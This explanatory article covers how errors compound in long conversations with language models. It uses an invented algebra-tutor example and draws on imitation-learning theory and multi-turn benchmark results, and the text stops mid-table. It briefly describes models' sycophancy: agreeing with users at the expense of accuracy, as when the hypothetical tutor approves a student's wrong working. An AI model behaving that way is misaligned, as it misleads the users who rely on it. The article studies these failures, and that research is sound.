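# How errors build up in long conversations with language models

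## How does a conversation differ from a single question?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Much of the testing of these models uses single questions, with a grader marking each answer. But users often have longer conversations. A pupil might work through a chapter of algebra with a tutoring bot, or someone might talk to a companion app every evening for weeks. A mistake in such a conversation stays in the text that the model reads before its next reply, and the user may already have acted on it. Researchers have studied this buildup of errors under several names, including "compounding error" and "contextual drag".

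### How a chat model writes a reply

Even in a chat, the model only continues a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Chat templates*, Hugging Face's guide for developers, explains how software turns a chat into such a sequence. The software joins all the messages into one text and adds markers showing who wrote each one. The last marker opens an assistant reply, and the model writes what comes after it. If a developer leaves that marker out, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

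The context is the text a model reads before it writes its next reply. The model retains nothing of the conversation between replies, so the earlier messages must be supplied again each time. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tells developers that each request is independent and that they should include the model's previous output in the next input. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* gives the same instruction for Claude, though a newer feature lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation for a few minutes. Each reply "becomes part of a future input", as Anthropic's *Context windows* puts it. Anthropic explains on its support site that developers also send back the hidden reasoning Claude produced before earlier replies, so faulty reasoning can stay in the context too.

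A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. The assistant history is the model's earlier replies as they appear in the context. In a one-shot setting, the user states the whole task in one message and the model answers once, so there is no assistant history. By the tenth turn of a lesson, the assistant history may be most of what the model reads. It doesn't have to be genuine, because developers can write earlier assistant messages themselves, according to Anthropic's guide. Researchers can therefore plant an error in the history, or remove one, and watch what the model does next.

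### One wrong rule over four turns

Suppose a student asks a tutoring chatbot how to expand (a+b)², and the chatbot replies that it equals a² + b². This is wrong because the chatbot has dropped the middle term: (a+b)(a+b) multiplies out to a² + 2ab + b².

In the second turn, the student applies the rule to homework, writes that (x+3)² must be x² + 9, and asks whether that is right. The tutor's context now contains its own formula and a line from the student that agrees with it, and the tutor answers yes. In the third turn, the student solves (x+3)² = 25 by writing x² + 9 = 25, so x² = 16, so x is 4 or −4. Each step after the first line follows from the one before, and the tutor approves the working, although the true solutions are 2 and −8. In the fourth turn, the student asks for a revision sheet for tomorrow's test. The tutor puts the false rule at the top and adds, by analogy, that (a+b)³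 equals a³ + b³.

When the tutor writes that sheet, its context already contains five passages that state, use or approve the false rule, three from the tutor and two from the student. The tutor and the student appear to agree, but all five passages stem from one mistake. This is an example of compounding, in which an early error makes later errors more likely or more harmful. Here it did both, since the tutor produced a new false rule for cubes and the student will take the old one into an exam.

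Now suppose the student is a little more suspicious. The first turn is the same, but in the second the student tries a = 1 and b = 1, gets 4 on one side and 2 on the other, and objects. The tutor multiplies out the brackets, finds the missing 2ab and corrects the rule. In the third turn the student writes x² + 6x + 9 = 25 and gets 2 and −8. The revision sheet in the fourth turn has the right rule. Recovery is a return to correct behaviour after an error, and here it took the user's help. The tutor could also have recovered alone, by multiplying out (x+3)² in the second turn before saying yes.

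### Three routes for an error

The wrong rule can spread through this conversation in three ways, which often operate together but which researchers can partly separate.

The most direct difference is that in a conversation the model rereads its own errors. They stay in the context, and a program that continues text tends to continue in the same vein. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how incorrect text affects 11 models. The researchers put one or two incorrect worked solutions before a problem, told the model to check each one before solving the problem afresh, and compared the results with answers to the problem alone. On a hard subset of questions from a 2024 American mathematics competition, one incorrect solution cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, from 52% to 18%. GPT-5's accuracy hardly changed on those questions but fell by about six points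 on a set from another competition. For a puzzle where the player must reach 24 with four given numbers, the researchers wrote each solution as a tree and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions were closer to the incorrect ones when the model had seen them first, which suggests that the models were reusing the structure of the bad reasoning.

The incorrect solutions in that experiment came from a few open models and were placed in the prompt as drafts, so the result concerns wrong text in the context generally, not the assistant's own earlier turns in particular. It still bears on the repaired version of the lesson, because the false rule remains in the tutor's context after the correction. When Cheng and colleagues stated in the prompt that the draft was wrong, accuracy still fell on most of the tasks. The tutor may well recover better than that if the student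 supplies a counterexample and the tutor then writes out the right formula, because these provide more information than a statement that the draft is wrong.

In user uptake, the error passes through the user. The student bases the next request on the false rule, restating it in their own words and in a new form (x² + 9), so deleting the tutor's earlier replies would not remove it. To correct the error, the model also has to contradict the user, and many models tend towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy.

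The user is often the best hope of recovering from an error. *PersonaForge* (2026) reports that users explicitly signalled an error in 38.7% of multi-turn sessions with AI agents that run tools and edit files, based on a list of words typical of corrections. Only 316 of those corrections concerned hallucination, the confident invention of facts, while some 2,100 concerned a wrong approach. Hallucinations may have been rarer than other faults, or users may have let them pass because people can object only to what they recognise as wrong. A student learning the expansion of (a+b)² for the first time, for example, would struggle to spot an error in it.

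The last cause is distribution shift, a difference between the conversations on which a model was trained or tested and those it has in use. A model can cause this shift by making a mistake, as Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* with the example of a mathematics tutor. Suppose the training logs contain only lessons that an expert guided well. A small logical mistake in the first turn then leads to a situation missing from the logs, in which the student is confused or points out the mistake. The model was not trained to recover from this situation, so it is prone to make further mistakes. The team calls this policy-induced shift, where "policy" is the term in reinforcement learning (training by reward) for how a model chooses its replies. They also derive a bound on how fast the damage can grow with the number of turns.

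In the invented lesson, the student objects, but the objection is also unfamiliar to the tutor. The repair therefore needed both a student who noticed the error and a tutor whose training had covered how to respond to the objection.

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted artificial errors into chains of reasoning and trained models to recognise and correct them. The training brought no significant improvement, even on simple artificial tasks, and models that did catch their own errors often repeated them straight afterwards. The researchers attribute much of the failure to distribution shift, because the inserted errors differed from the ones the models made themselves. The study tested single chains of reasoning, not conversations, but a tutoring model trained only on other people's mistakes would seem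 to face the same problem.

### Why this is not forgetting

Long conversations also go wrong when a model loses earlier details. It may overlook something from forty messages back, or never receive it, since Anthropic notes that some chat interfaces drop the oldest text as new text comes in. Lost context accounts for about 7,000 of the users' corrections in *PersonaForge*, more than any other cause. But the whole lesson in the tutor example fits on a page, and the tutor forgot none of it. The trouble came from how the tutor used it.

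Errors accumulate as a conversation gets longer, so it is hard to tell whether a later failure comes from the length or from the earlier errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a small dictionary that matched five-letter words to whole numbers. In every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers marked each addition separately, so a total that was already wrong did not count against later turns. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, any decline in accuracy by turn 100 must come from length. If accuracy at turn 100 falls further as the share of errors rises, the errors caused the additional decline.

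Both effects appeared. Larger models lost less accuracy as conversations grew longer, and very large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were correct. But their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. The exception was a group of "thinking" models from the Qwen3 family, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong.

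Thinking before answering doesn't reliably protect a model from earlier errors. Most of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested also reason at length, and many of them did worse when given wrong drafts. The most likely reason these results differ from those of Sinha and colleagues is the kind of error. Sinha and colleagues found no references to earlier answers in the Qwen3 models' reasoning, but the answers in that task were just numbers. A worked solution gives a model much more to imitate, especially when the prompt asks the model to examine it. A tutor's replies are mostly explanations, so they are more like the drafts than the running totals.

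### What a test has to include

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a tutoring model tends to build on its own mistakes, as in the example. A single-question test might ask for the expansion of (a+b)² a thousand times and find ten wrong answers. A model that would correct the mistake in its next turn would get the same score as one that would base a revision sheet on it.

Testing a model on a recorded conversation does not show how its own errors build up. A developer might take the transcript of a lesson with a human tutor, cut it off before the tutor's fourth reply, and have the model write that reply. If the human tutor gave the right rule in the first turn, the model never reads a mistake of its own and the student never relies on one. The developer can plant a false rule in the transcript, which usefully measures whether the model repairs an error that somebody else put there.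 But this does not show how often the model would make such an error itself, or how the student would have responded to the model's wording.

Let hₜ be the conversation up to and including the user's message in turn t. The model draws its reply aₜ from a distribution π(· | hₜ), and the user draws the next message from U(· | hₜ, aₜ). In use, the model replies to histories that π and U produce together. A one-shot test measures π only at h₁. Testing on a fixed log of conversations measures π at later histories, but a different model helped produce them.

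| Test | Source of the earlier replies | Source of the user's messages | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | none | a fixed prompt | everything after the first reply |
| Last reply to a recorded conversation | the log | the log | the model's own path to that point |
| Replay of recorded user messages | usually the model under test | the log | the user's reaction to new replies |
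| Live conversation | the model under test | a person or a simulated user | real users' habits, where a program plays the user |

According to *SimulatorArena* (2025), testers before large language models gave a system a human-written history and marked single responses, and later benchmarks such as MT-Bench still relied on user messages written in advance. Replaying fixed user messages is still useful because it can isolate the effect of rereading. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2027), Li, Fu and colleagues do this by rerunning finished conversations with the same user messages and altering only the assistant history. They state that their estimates exclude any effect that arises because the user later adapts. In the invented lesson, for example, a replay would deliver the line x² + 9 in the second turn even if the tutor had given the correct rule in the first.

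In a live test, the user's messages depend on the model's replies. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), for example, has Claude Sonnet 5 play the user for up to six turns. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whether models keep up with a user's changing requirements, measured how much difference live testing makes. On 200 matched cases, the average pass rates were close: 36.5% live, 35.0% with replayed user messages, and 32.5% when the tested model wrote only the last reply to a recorded dialogue.

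The individual verdicts were far less stable and depended partly on which model had produced the conversation. Chen and colleagues picked scenarios that one model had passed live and another had failed, and gave the failing model the other's conversation. The failing model then passed in 45.8% of cases when it received only the user messages, and in 62.5% when it received the whole dialogue up to the last reply. When a model that had passed was given a conversation from one that had failed, it failed in 54.2% and 60.4% of cases, respectively. When models reused their own conversations, the verdict changed in 3.6% of cases with only the user messages and in none with the whole dialogue.

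Fixed logs are more misleading for some tests than for others. *AMemGym* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026) compared live conversations with logs from GPT-4.1 in a test of how well assistants remember changing facts about a user. The two methods ranked eight plain language models similarly, although Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite placed third in live conversations and fifth on the logs. Rankings changed more for assistants with added memory software, and the setup that placed first in live conversations placed fourth on the logs. A log may therefore be enough for a rough ranking of plain models on recall, but it is a poor guide when the assistant's choices affect what happens next, as they do in tutoring.

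Live testing has its own weakness when a program plays the user. If the simulated user behaves unlike real people, the model learns or is scored in conversations that real users would not have, a problem Wang and colleagues call simulator-induced shift. They found that ordinary simulators tend to accept wrong replies or give away the correct answer too early. A simulated student that accepts wrong replies would never try a = 1 and b = 1, and one that gives away answers would mention the missing 2ab before the tutor had a chance to find it.

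## How fast can errors grow with the number of turns?

A simple argument suggests that long conversations will almost certainly go wrong. If a model makes a mistake in a fraction e of its steps, its chance of making no mistakes in n steps is (1−e)ⁿ. A tutor that errs in 2% of its turns would have an 82% chance of getting through a 10-turn lesson without a mistake, but only a 45% chance over 40 turns.

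The formula assumes that errors are independent, so a mistake in one turn doesn't change the chance of a mistake in the next. Compounding breaks this assumption. Suppose the tutor still errs in 2% of its turns overall, but its errors come in runs of five, each within a single lesson. A ten-turn lesson contains 0.2 errors on average, so 96% of lessons have no errors and the rest have five. The formula therefore underestimates the share of error-free lessons, and it doesn't show how many errors the others contain.

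Anyone who uses the formula to predict failure also assumes that recovery is impossible. A lesson then counts as a failure whether the tutor corrects the false rule after the student tests it or the rule ends up on a revision sheet. How much harm errors do in a long conversation depends mostly on what happens after the first one. Researchers worked out much of the theory for robots and video games, well before ChatGPT.

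### Copying an expert

Imitation learning trains a program to copy an expert's decisions. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the program learns from recordings to predict what the expert did in each situation. Statistical theory usually assumes that a program will meet the same mix of examples in use as in training. Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out that the program's actions violate this assumption because they determine what it sees next. In a racing game, for example, a program that drifts towards the edge of the track may see views that are missing from a good driver's recordings. Their paper, *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the guarantee for behaviour cloning worsens with the square of the task's length.

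The square comes from adding up the probability of an earlier error over all the steps. Let H be the number of steps in the task, and let the loss at each step be between 0 and 1. Let ε be the learner's error rate in situations that the expert's actions lead to, which is what a test on recorded data measures. The probability that the learner has made at least one error by step t is at most tε. In the worst case it never recovers, and the loss is 1 at every step from the first error onwards. The expected extra loss is then at most ε(1 + 2 + … + H), which equals εH(H+1)/2. The bound is usually stated as H²ε, which is simpler but looser.

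Errors do grow this fast in some tasks. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. During training the previous item is always correct, but in use it is the learner's own prediction. The paper's formula for the expected number of mistakes fits a string of zeros and ones in which one wrong digit makes the next wrong too, until a second error cancels the first. At an error rate of 2%, the formula gives about 1 mistake in 10 steps and about 10 in 40 steps. If errors did not carry over, the figures would be 0.2 and 0.8.

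### Practising on one's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues also proved a better bound for a learner whose error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself. If a single mistake can add at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the extra cost of the whole task is at most uHε.

The proof starts with the learner taking every step, then lets the expert take the last step, then the last two, and so on until the expert takes them all. Each change replaces one of the learner's actions with the expert's, which matters only when the two disagree. They disagree with probability ε on average, and each disagreement adds at most u to the loss. There are H changes, so the total difference in loss is at most uHε.

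If a good tutor could repair a false rule within a turn or two, u stays small however long the lesson lasts, and errors grow only in proportion to its length. But if the mistake makes the student stop trusting the tutor and ignore everything that follows, even an expert could not rescue the lesson. Then u could be as large as the number of turns remaining, and the growth is quadratic again.

The linear bound is only useful if the learner makes few errors in the situations it reaches itself, and behaviour cloning doesn't train for that. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", to fix this. The expert first performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings. Then the learner performs the task, and the expert notes what it would have done in every situation the learner reached. The learner retrains on all the examples collected so far, and the cycle repeats.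 After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH, at least one of the learners trained has an extra cost of at most uHε_N plus a constant, where ε_N is the error rate of the best single policy across all the situations collected.

That guarantee assumes unlimited practice runs in each round and a strongly convex training loss, which large neural networks generally don't have. ε_N may be higher than the original ε, since one policy now has to handle situations that follow mistakes as well as those that don't. For a tutoring model, the procedure would require a skilled teacher to write the correct reply to a student who has just applied the model's own false rule. Artificial errors like those of Wu, Kapur and colleagues would probably be a poor substitute.

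### From games to dialogue

Wang and colleagues' bound for policy-induced shift applies the quadratic argument to conversations. It compares the trained model's policy, π, with a reference policy, π′, such as the one that produced the training logs. The conversation has H turns, numbered from 0 to H−1, and J is the expected total reward.

The result depends on two quantities. The per-turn deviation εₜ measures how differently π and π′ reply to the same history, averaged over the histories that π′ produces. The history mismatch Δₜ measures how far the histories produced by π and π′ have diverged by turn t. Both use the ℓ1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each possible reply or history. It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 2 when no reply or history is possible under both. A distance of 0.02 means one percentage point of probability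 has moved from some replies to others.

The derivation has four steps:

1. Both policies face the same mix of opening messages, so Δ₀ = 0.
2. At turn t, each policy adds a reply to the history. The resulting pairs of history and reply can differ because the histories already differed, which contributes at most Δₜ, or because the policies answer the same history differently, which contributes at most εₜ. The mismatch between pairs is therefore at most Δₜ + εₜ.
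3. The user then responds. Since the same user model applies in both cases, the response cannot widen the gap. Hence Δₜ₊₁ ≤ Δₜ + εₜ, and applying this turn after turn gives Δₜ ≤ ε₀ + ε₁ + … + εₜ₋₁.
4. If the reward in each turn lies between −Rₘₐₓ and Rₘₐₓ, the expected rewards at turn t differ by at most Rₘₐₓ(Δₜ + εₜ), which is no more than Rₘₐₓ(ε₀ + … + εₜ). When these limits are added over all turns, ε₀ appears H times, ε₁ appears H−1 times, and the last deviation appears once.

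The result is

|J(π) − J(π′)| ≤ Rₘₐₓ × Σ (H−i)εᵢ, with i running from 0 to H−1.

An early deviation matters most because it can affect every later turn. If the deviation is 0.02 in every turn and the maximum reward is 1 per turn, the bound for 10 turns is 0.02 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 0.02 × 55 = 1.1, out of a maximum total reward of 10. For 40 turns, it is 0.02 × 820 = 16.4 out of 40.

A conversation four times as long thus has a bound about 15 times as large. As a share of the maximum reward, the bound rises from 11% to 41%, roughly in proportion to the length. The total grows quadratically partly because more reward can be lost in a longer conversation. If the only reward comes at the end, as in the training experiments of Wang and colleagues, only the last term in step 4 matters. The bound is then Rₘₐₓ times the sum of the deviations, which grows linearly, from 0.2 out of 1 for 10 turns to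 0.8 out of 1 for 40.

A parallel theorem covers simulator-induced shift. This time the model's policy stays the same and the user changes. Let δₜ be the ℓ1 distance between the responses of a real user and those of a simulated one, averaged over the histories and replies that arise with real users. By nearly the same steps,

|J_real(π) − J_sim(π)| ≤ Rₘₐₓ × Σ (H−i)δᵢ.

Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that proposes a badly flawed edit to a document. If the simulator accepts the edit when a real user would reject it, the model's score in simulation may be far from its score with people. With δ = 0.02 in every turn, the limits on the gap between the two scores are again 1.1 and 16.4.

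### Why an upper bound is not a forecast

Wang and colleagues prove that the loss from training on fixed logs cannot exceed a quadratic limit. This is weaker than their description of errors as compounding quadratically, because the actual loss may be far smaller, depending on how the model behaves once the conversation no longer resembles the logs.

Three hypothetical tutors each err in 2% of turns while the lesson is on track. They get the same score on a fixed log of good lessons and differ only in how they behave after an error. The table shows the expected number of incorrect turns for each, with the worst-case figure εH(H+1)/2 for comparison.

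| After an error, the tutor | Wrong turns in 10 | Wrong turns in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| errs in the next turn no more often than before | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| has a 50% chance of recovering in each later turn | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| never recovers | 1.0 | 12.8 |
| Upper bound | 1.1 | 16.4 |

Over 40 turns, the tutor that never recovers gives 16 times as many wrong replies as the one whose errors are isolated. With even a 50% chance of recovery, the number of wrong replies stays roughly proportional to the length of the conversation.

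The bound becomes uninformative for long conversations. At 100 turns with ε = 0.02 it is 101, but the maximum total reward is 100. The ℓ1 distance also ignores meaning. If a model always opens with "Certainly" where the reference opens with "Of course", the distance between them is 2, the maximum, even if every explanation is equally good. The theorem also limits the difference between two policies in either direction, so a model that teaches better than the teaching in the logs still counts as deviating.

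### When plain imitation is enough

Under certain conditions, a learner can also avoid the quadratic penalty without an expert to correct it, by training with the ordinary loss for language models. For each recorded token, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Summed over a conversation, these losses equal the negative logarithm of the probability that the model would have produced all of the expert's replies, given the user's messages. Training therefore raises the probability that the model replies as the expert did throughout a whole conversation.

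In the simplest case, the expert always gives the same reply to the same history, and training must choose among M candidate models, one of which matches the expert exactly. Training picks a candidate that reproduces every reply in N recorded conversations. A candidate that would depart from the expert somewhere in a conversation with probability p matches one recording with probability 1−p, and all N with probability (1−p)ᴺ, which is at most exp(−pN). The chance that any candidate at least this bad matches all N recordings is then at most M × exp(−pN). Setting this bound to 5% gives p = ln(20M)/N.

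The number of turns doesn't appear in that result. With a million candidates and 10,000 recordings, the chosen model departs from the expert in at most 0.17% of conversations (with 95% confidence), whether they last 10 turns or 40. If each conversation gets a total score between 0 and R, the model's expected loss compared with the expert is at most 0.17% of R.

This is compatible with the quadratic bound, which limits how fast errors can grow with task length for a given error rate per step. Here the error rate per step shrinks as conversations get longer, because each recording contains more examples of the same behaviour.

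However, this guarantee depends on demanding conditions. The total reward must not grow with the number of turns; if it does, the loss can grow linearly. The model must apply the same rule in every turn, since otherwise the number of candidates would grow with the length of the conversation. The expert's behaviour must be among the candidates, and the recorded users must resemble the users the model will meet. Human experts also vary their replies, in which case the guarantee generally improves more slowly with data, at a rate that depends on the square root of N instead of N. A company that trains a small model on a few thousand lessons from a much better tutor may meet few of these conditions.

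The argument also depends on training finding a model that fits the recordings, and small imperfections can matter a great deal. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) trained networks to imitate an expert controlling a simulated walking robot, using 1,000 recordings of 1,000 steps each. The error in predicting the next action fell smoothly during training, but the total reward over a full walk fluctuated widely, even between consecutive updates to the network. The fluctuations persisted when the researchers supplied fresh recordings at every update.

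Block and colleagues traced the swings to random noise in the training updates, which the robot's movements amplified. Averaging the network's parameters over many updates largely removed the swings. Small errors matter more for a walking robot than in a conversation, since a misstep can end in a fall, and the team calls its study of language models preliminary. Still, a developer who compares versions of a chatbot only by next-token loss could miss large differences in how well they handle long conversations.

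### Do text models recover by themselves?

Errors might also build up within a single piece of text. During training, a language model predicts each token from text that people wrote, which is called teacher forcing, but when it writes, it continues from its own tokens. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and they have disagreed about whether it makes errors accumulate.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested whether a model trained on Wikipedia articles writes better after a passage by a person than after one of its own. If errors accumulate, it should, and the difference should grow with the length of the passage. The model did about equally well after both kinds of passage. For passages of 20 to 60 words, the ratio between the two scores on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human text, stayed between 0.998 and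 1.003. Shuffling the words of the human passage made the model's continuations only moderately worse. The ratio then ranged from 1.06 for 20 words to 1.10 for 60, so more damage did have more effect. He and colleagues concluded that the model has an ability to recover and that the field may have overestimated exposure bias.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. They showed that teacher forcing is a form of behaviour cloning, so the bounds from imitation learning apply, and total error lies between Hε if errors don't accumulate and H²ε in the worst case. They then had a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages up to 512 tokens, and judged its output against a second copy with extra training on Wikipedia. Accumulated error grew almost quadratically with length.

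When GPT-2 always chose the most probable next token, its total error was 61% above the level expected without accumulation. The worst case, H²ε, would have been hundreds of times that level. Error grew faster than linearly, but over these lengths it stayed much closer to linear than to quadratic growth.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the models picked their words. He and colleagues drew each word at random according to the model's probabilities. When Arora and colleagues did the same, the excess error fell to 39%, but it rose to 70% when they searched for the most probable whole passage. Arora and colleagues also measured correctness with a language model that had not been trained on GPT-2's garbled text, so their measurements may be least reliable where the text is worst.

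Neither experiment settles the question for chatbots, because the models are small and old and no user takes part. He and colleagues also define recovery as a return to normal-looking prose, but a tutor can build on an error such as a² + b² in perfect English. Newer models showed both patterns in the running-total task of Sinha, Arun and colleagues, where every answer was either right or wrong.

### Measured divergence in coding agents

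In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (December 2025) measured something close to the history mismatch in the dialogue theorem. They studied coding agents, which fix software bugs by reading files, editing them and running tests over dozens of turns. The expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the students were two open models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained on recordings of the expert's work.

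Each model made 50 attempts in total at the same 10 problems. At every turn, the researchers converted the full history into a list of 4,096 numbers representing its content, and compared the distribution of the students' histories with that of the expert's. The distance between the two distributions fell slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and kept rising more slowly after that. Random subsets of the expert's own attempts stayed close to one another throughout, so ordinary variation between attempts does not by itself explain the rise.

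This supports the first half of the theory, that imitators end up in situations their expert did not record. It doesn't show how much the divergence harms the agent's work, because an agent can reach a good fix by an unusual route. Later turns are also harder to interpret, since attempts that finish early drop out and those that remain may be the ones that got stuck. In addition, a coding agent's history consists largely of files and test results, which can't come to believe a false rule the way a student can.

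Lauffer and colleagues also describe an attempt in which a student model failed to find a bug in its first 29 turns. They then had the expert continue from the same history, without telling it that another model had written the earlier steps. The expert found the bug and submitted a working fix. In this case, at least, the expert could still recover from the student's errors, as the linear bound requires.

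## How much accuracy is lost when a task is spread over several turns?

The bounds from imitation learning give the worst case for a long conversation but not the typical one. A direct way to measure the typical case is to give a model the same task twice, once in a single message and once bit by bit, as people often do when they haven't yet worked out everything they want. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* with 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

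### The same task, whole and in pieces

One of the tasks is a school maths problem. Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long until he has 60? Eight melt each hour, so the pile grows by 12 an hour and Jay needs five hours.

In the one-shot setting, the model reads all of this in one message. For the other version, the researchers cut the problem into five pieces, roughly as follows:

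1. How long will it take Jay to get ready?
2. His opponent is his sister.
3. His speed is 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He needs 60 altogether.
5. Every quarter of an hour, two of them melt.

In a sharded conversation, the user reveals at most one piece per turn, and the model replies each time. The piece that states the goal always comes first. If the others arrive in the order above, a model that answers after the fourth piece will answer three hours, which it then has to correct when the fifth piece arrives.

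A language model drafted the pieces, and the researchers reviewed them all by hand. GPT-4o-mini usually played the user, choosing whichever remaining piece best suited the conversation. The researchers did not tell the tested model that the task would arrive in pieces. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. Laban and colleagues scored the model on its best answer from any turn, which favours the sharded version because a lucky guess partway through gets full credit.

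Besides solving maths problems, the models wrote Python functions, database queries, commands for software tools, captions for tables, and summaries of about 20 documents. Each task had about 100 examples, and each model tried every example ten times in each setting. As a control, the researchers also put all the pieces in one message as a bulleted list. If cutting up a task had removed information or made the wording confusing, the models would have done badly on the list too.

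### Where the 39% comes from

Scores on the bulleted list averaged 95% of the one-shot scores, so the new wording did little harm. But in sharded conversations every model did worse on every task, with an average loss of 39%.

That figure is an average of relative losses, with each task weighted equally. GPT-4o's score fell from 93.8 to 67.9 in maths and from 23.9 to 10.6 in summaries. The maths score fell by about twice as many points, but this was only 28% of its starting value, compared with 56% for summaries. Tasks on which models already did poorly can therefore raise the average loss a good deal.

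The paper's introduction also describes a fall from 90% to 65%. This is a loss of 25 points, or 28% of the starting score, and neither matches the 39%. The introduction doesn't show how the 90% and 65% were calculated, and they don't obviously follow from the detailed scores. For example, on the four tasks marked right or wrong, the 15 models average 84% in the one-shot setting and 49% in sharded conversations. The 39% does follow from the published scores, so it is safer to quote.

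The test compares one score for a whole conversation with one score for a single reply, so it doesn't measure the loss per turn. Most of the early replies could not have been right, because the model lacked the information. A 39% loss over five turns therefore doesn't mean that accuracy falls by 8% each turn, and the figure can't serve as the error rate ε in the bounds for imitation learning.

### Good runs and bad runs

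A model's ten attempts at the same example can turn out very differently. Laban and colleagues described the spread with two measures. If S is the set of ten scores, each between 0 and 100, then

aptitude A = P₉₀(S), and unreliability U = P₉₀(S) − P₁₀(S).

P₉₀ is the 90th percentile, roughly the score on a good run, and P₁₀ is the 10th percentile, roughly the score on a bad one. The researchers averaged both over all examples.

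Models with the same average score can differ widely in aptitude and unreliability. Suppose two models each succeed in 60% of attempts at ten examples. A consistent model might always solve six of them and never solve the other four, so its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. An erratic model might solve nine of them in six or seven attempts out of ten and never solve the last one, so its aptitude and unreliability are both 90.

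The real models became more erratic in sharded conversations. On average, aptitude fell by about 15% and unreliability rose by 112%, to around 50 points. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time, the score fell from 83 to 71 on a good run and from 70 to 20 on a bad run.

Splitting the loss into aptitude and unreliability can make it sound milder than it is. Under right-or-wrong marking, unreliability is roughly the share of examples that a model solves in some runs and fails in others. If a model went from solving each example in 95% of runs to solving each in 60%, its aptitude would stay near 100 and the whole loss would appear as unreliability. High aptitude is good news for developers because it means the model can still do the task when it comes in pieces. But a student who has one lesson with an AI tutor gets only one run, so the average score describes the student's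 prospects better than the 90th percentile does.

Developers can make a model less random by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks a word other than the most probable one. This cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 in the one-shot setting, but in sharded conversations it stayed at about 30, even with the temperature at zero for both the model and the simulated user. Commercial models aren't perfectly repeatable at zero temperature, and a difference of one token in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

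### When the pieces depend on one another

Models scored lower when they answered early. In maths and code, they averaged 30.9 when they first offered a full answer in the opening fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Later answers also tended to grow longer, as if the model were patching its old answer instead of starting again. Correct programs from sharded conversations were 27% longer than correct ones from the one-shot setting. Laban and colleagues suspect that models fill gaps with assumptions and then fail to drop them. These are correlations, and a model that answers late has also seen more of the task, so they don't show how much the early answers lowered the scores.

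A seventh task, by contrast, showed no loss. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated ten-sentence German documents, receiving two new sentences in each turn. A new sentence rarely changes the translation of earlier ones, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer. Spreading a task over several turns seems to do little harm unless a later message should make the model revise something it has already worked out.

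Laban and colleagues call their experiment a stress test, not a measurement of ordinary chats. The simulated user follows a narrow script, always supplies the whole task in the end, and never gives up. The tasks are in English and have answers that software can mark, so the results may not apply to tasks such as creative writing. The researchers think real conversations probably go worse. That may be true when people leave out details or misunderstand the model. But the simulated user rarely objected to a wrong answer, and a real user who objects can rescue a conversation, as the student with the false rule for (a+b)² did.

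### What newer models lose

The 15 models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest. In September 2026, Li and colleagues reported results for five models on the same 627 examples. They set the temperature to zero and marked only the final answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average loss was 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 had the best one-shot score but not the smallest loss, so a model's one-shot score doesn't predict how well it will handle conversation.

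Both studies tested GPT-4o, which lost an average of about 28 points across the six tasks in the study by Laban and colleagues and 19 in the one by Li and colleagues. Some difference in method evidently affects the result, although neither study shows which. The fairest way to measure progress is therefore to compare models within the later study, where GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 14 points and GPT-4o lost 19, a modest improvement.

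Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, found a much larger gap. (They are not the team behind *TurnFlow*.) They adapted 414 of the examples, from the four tasks with right-or-wrong marking, and also scored only the final reply. Across eight models, accuracy fell from 91.7% in the one-shot setting to 55.4% in sharded conversations, a drop of 36.3 points. The average covers very different results, as four of the models show:

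| Model | Code | Maths | Database queries | Tool commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96 → 93 | 95 → 77 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 |
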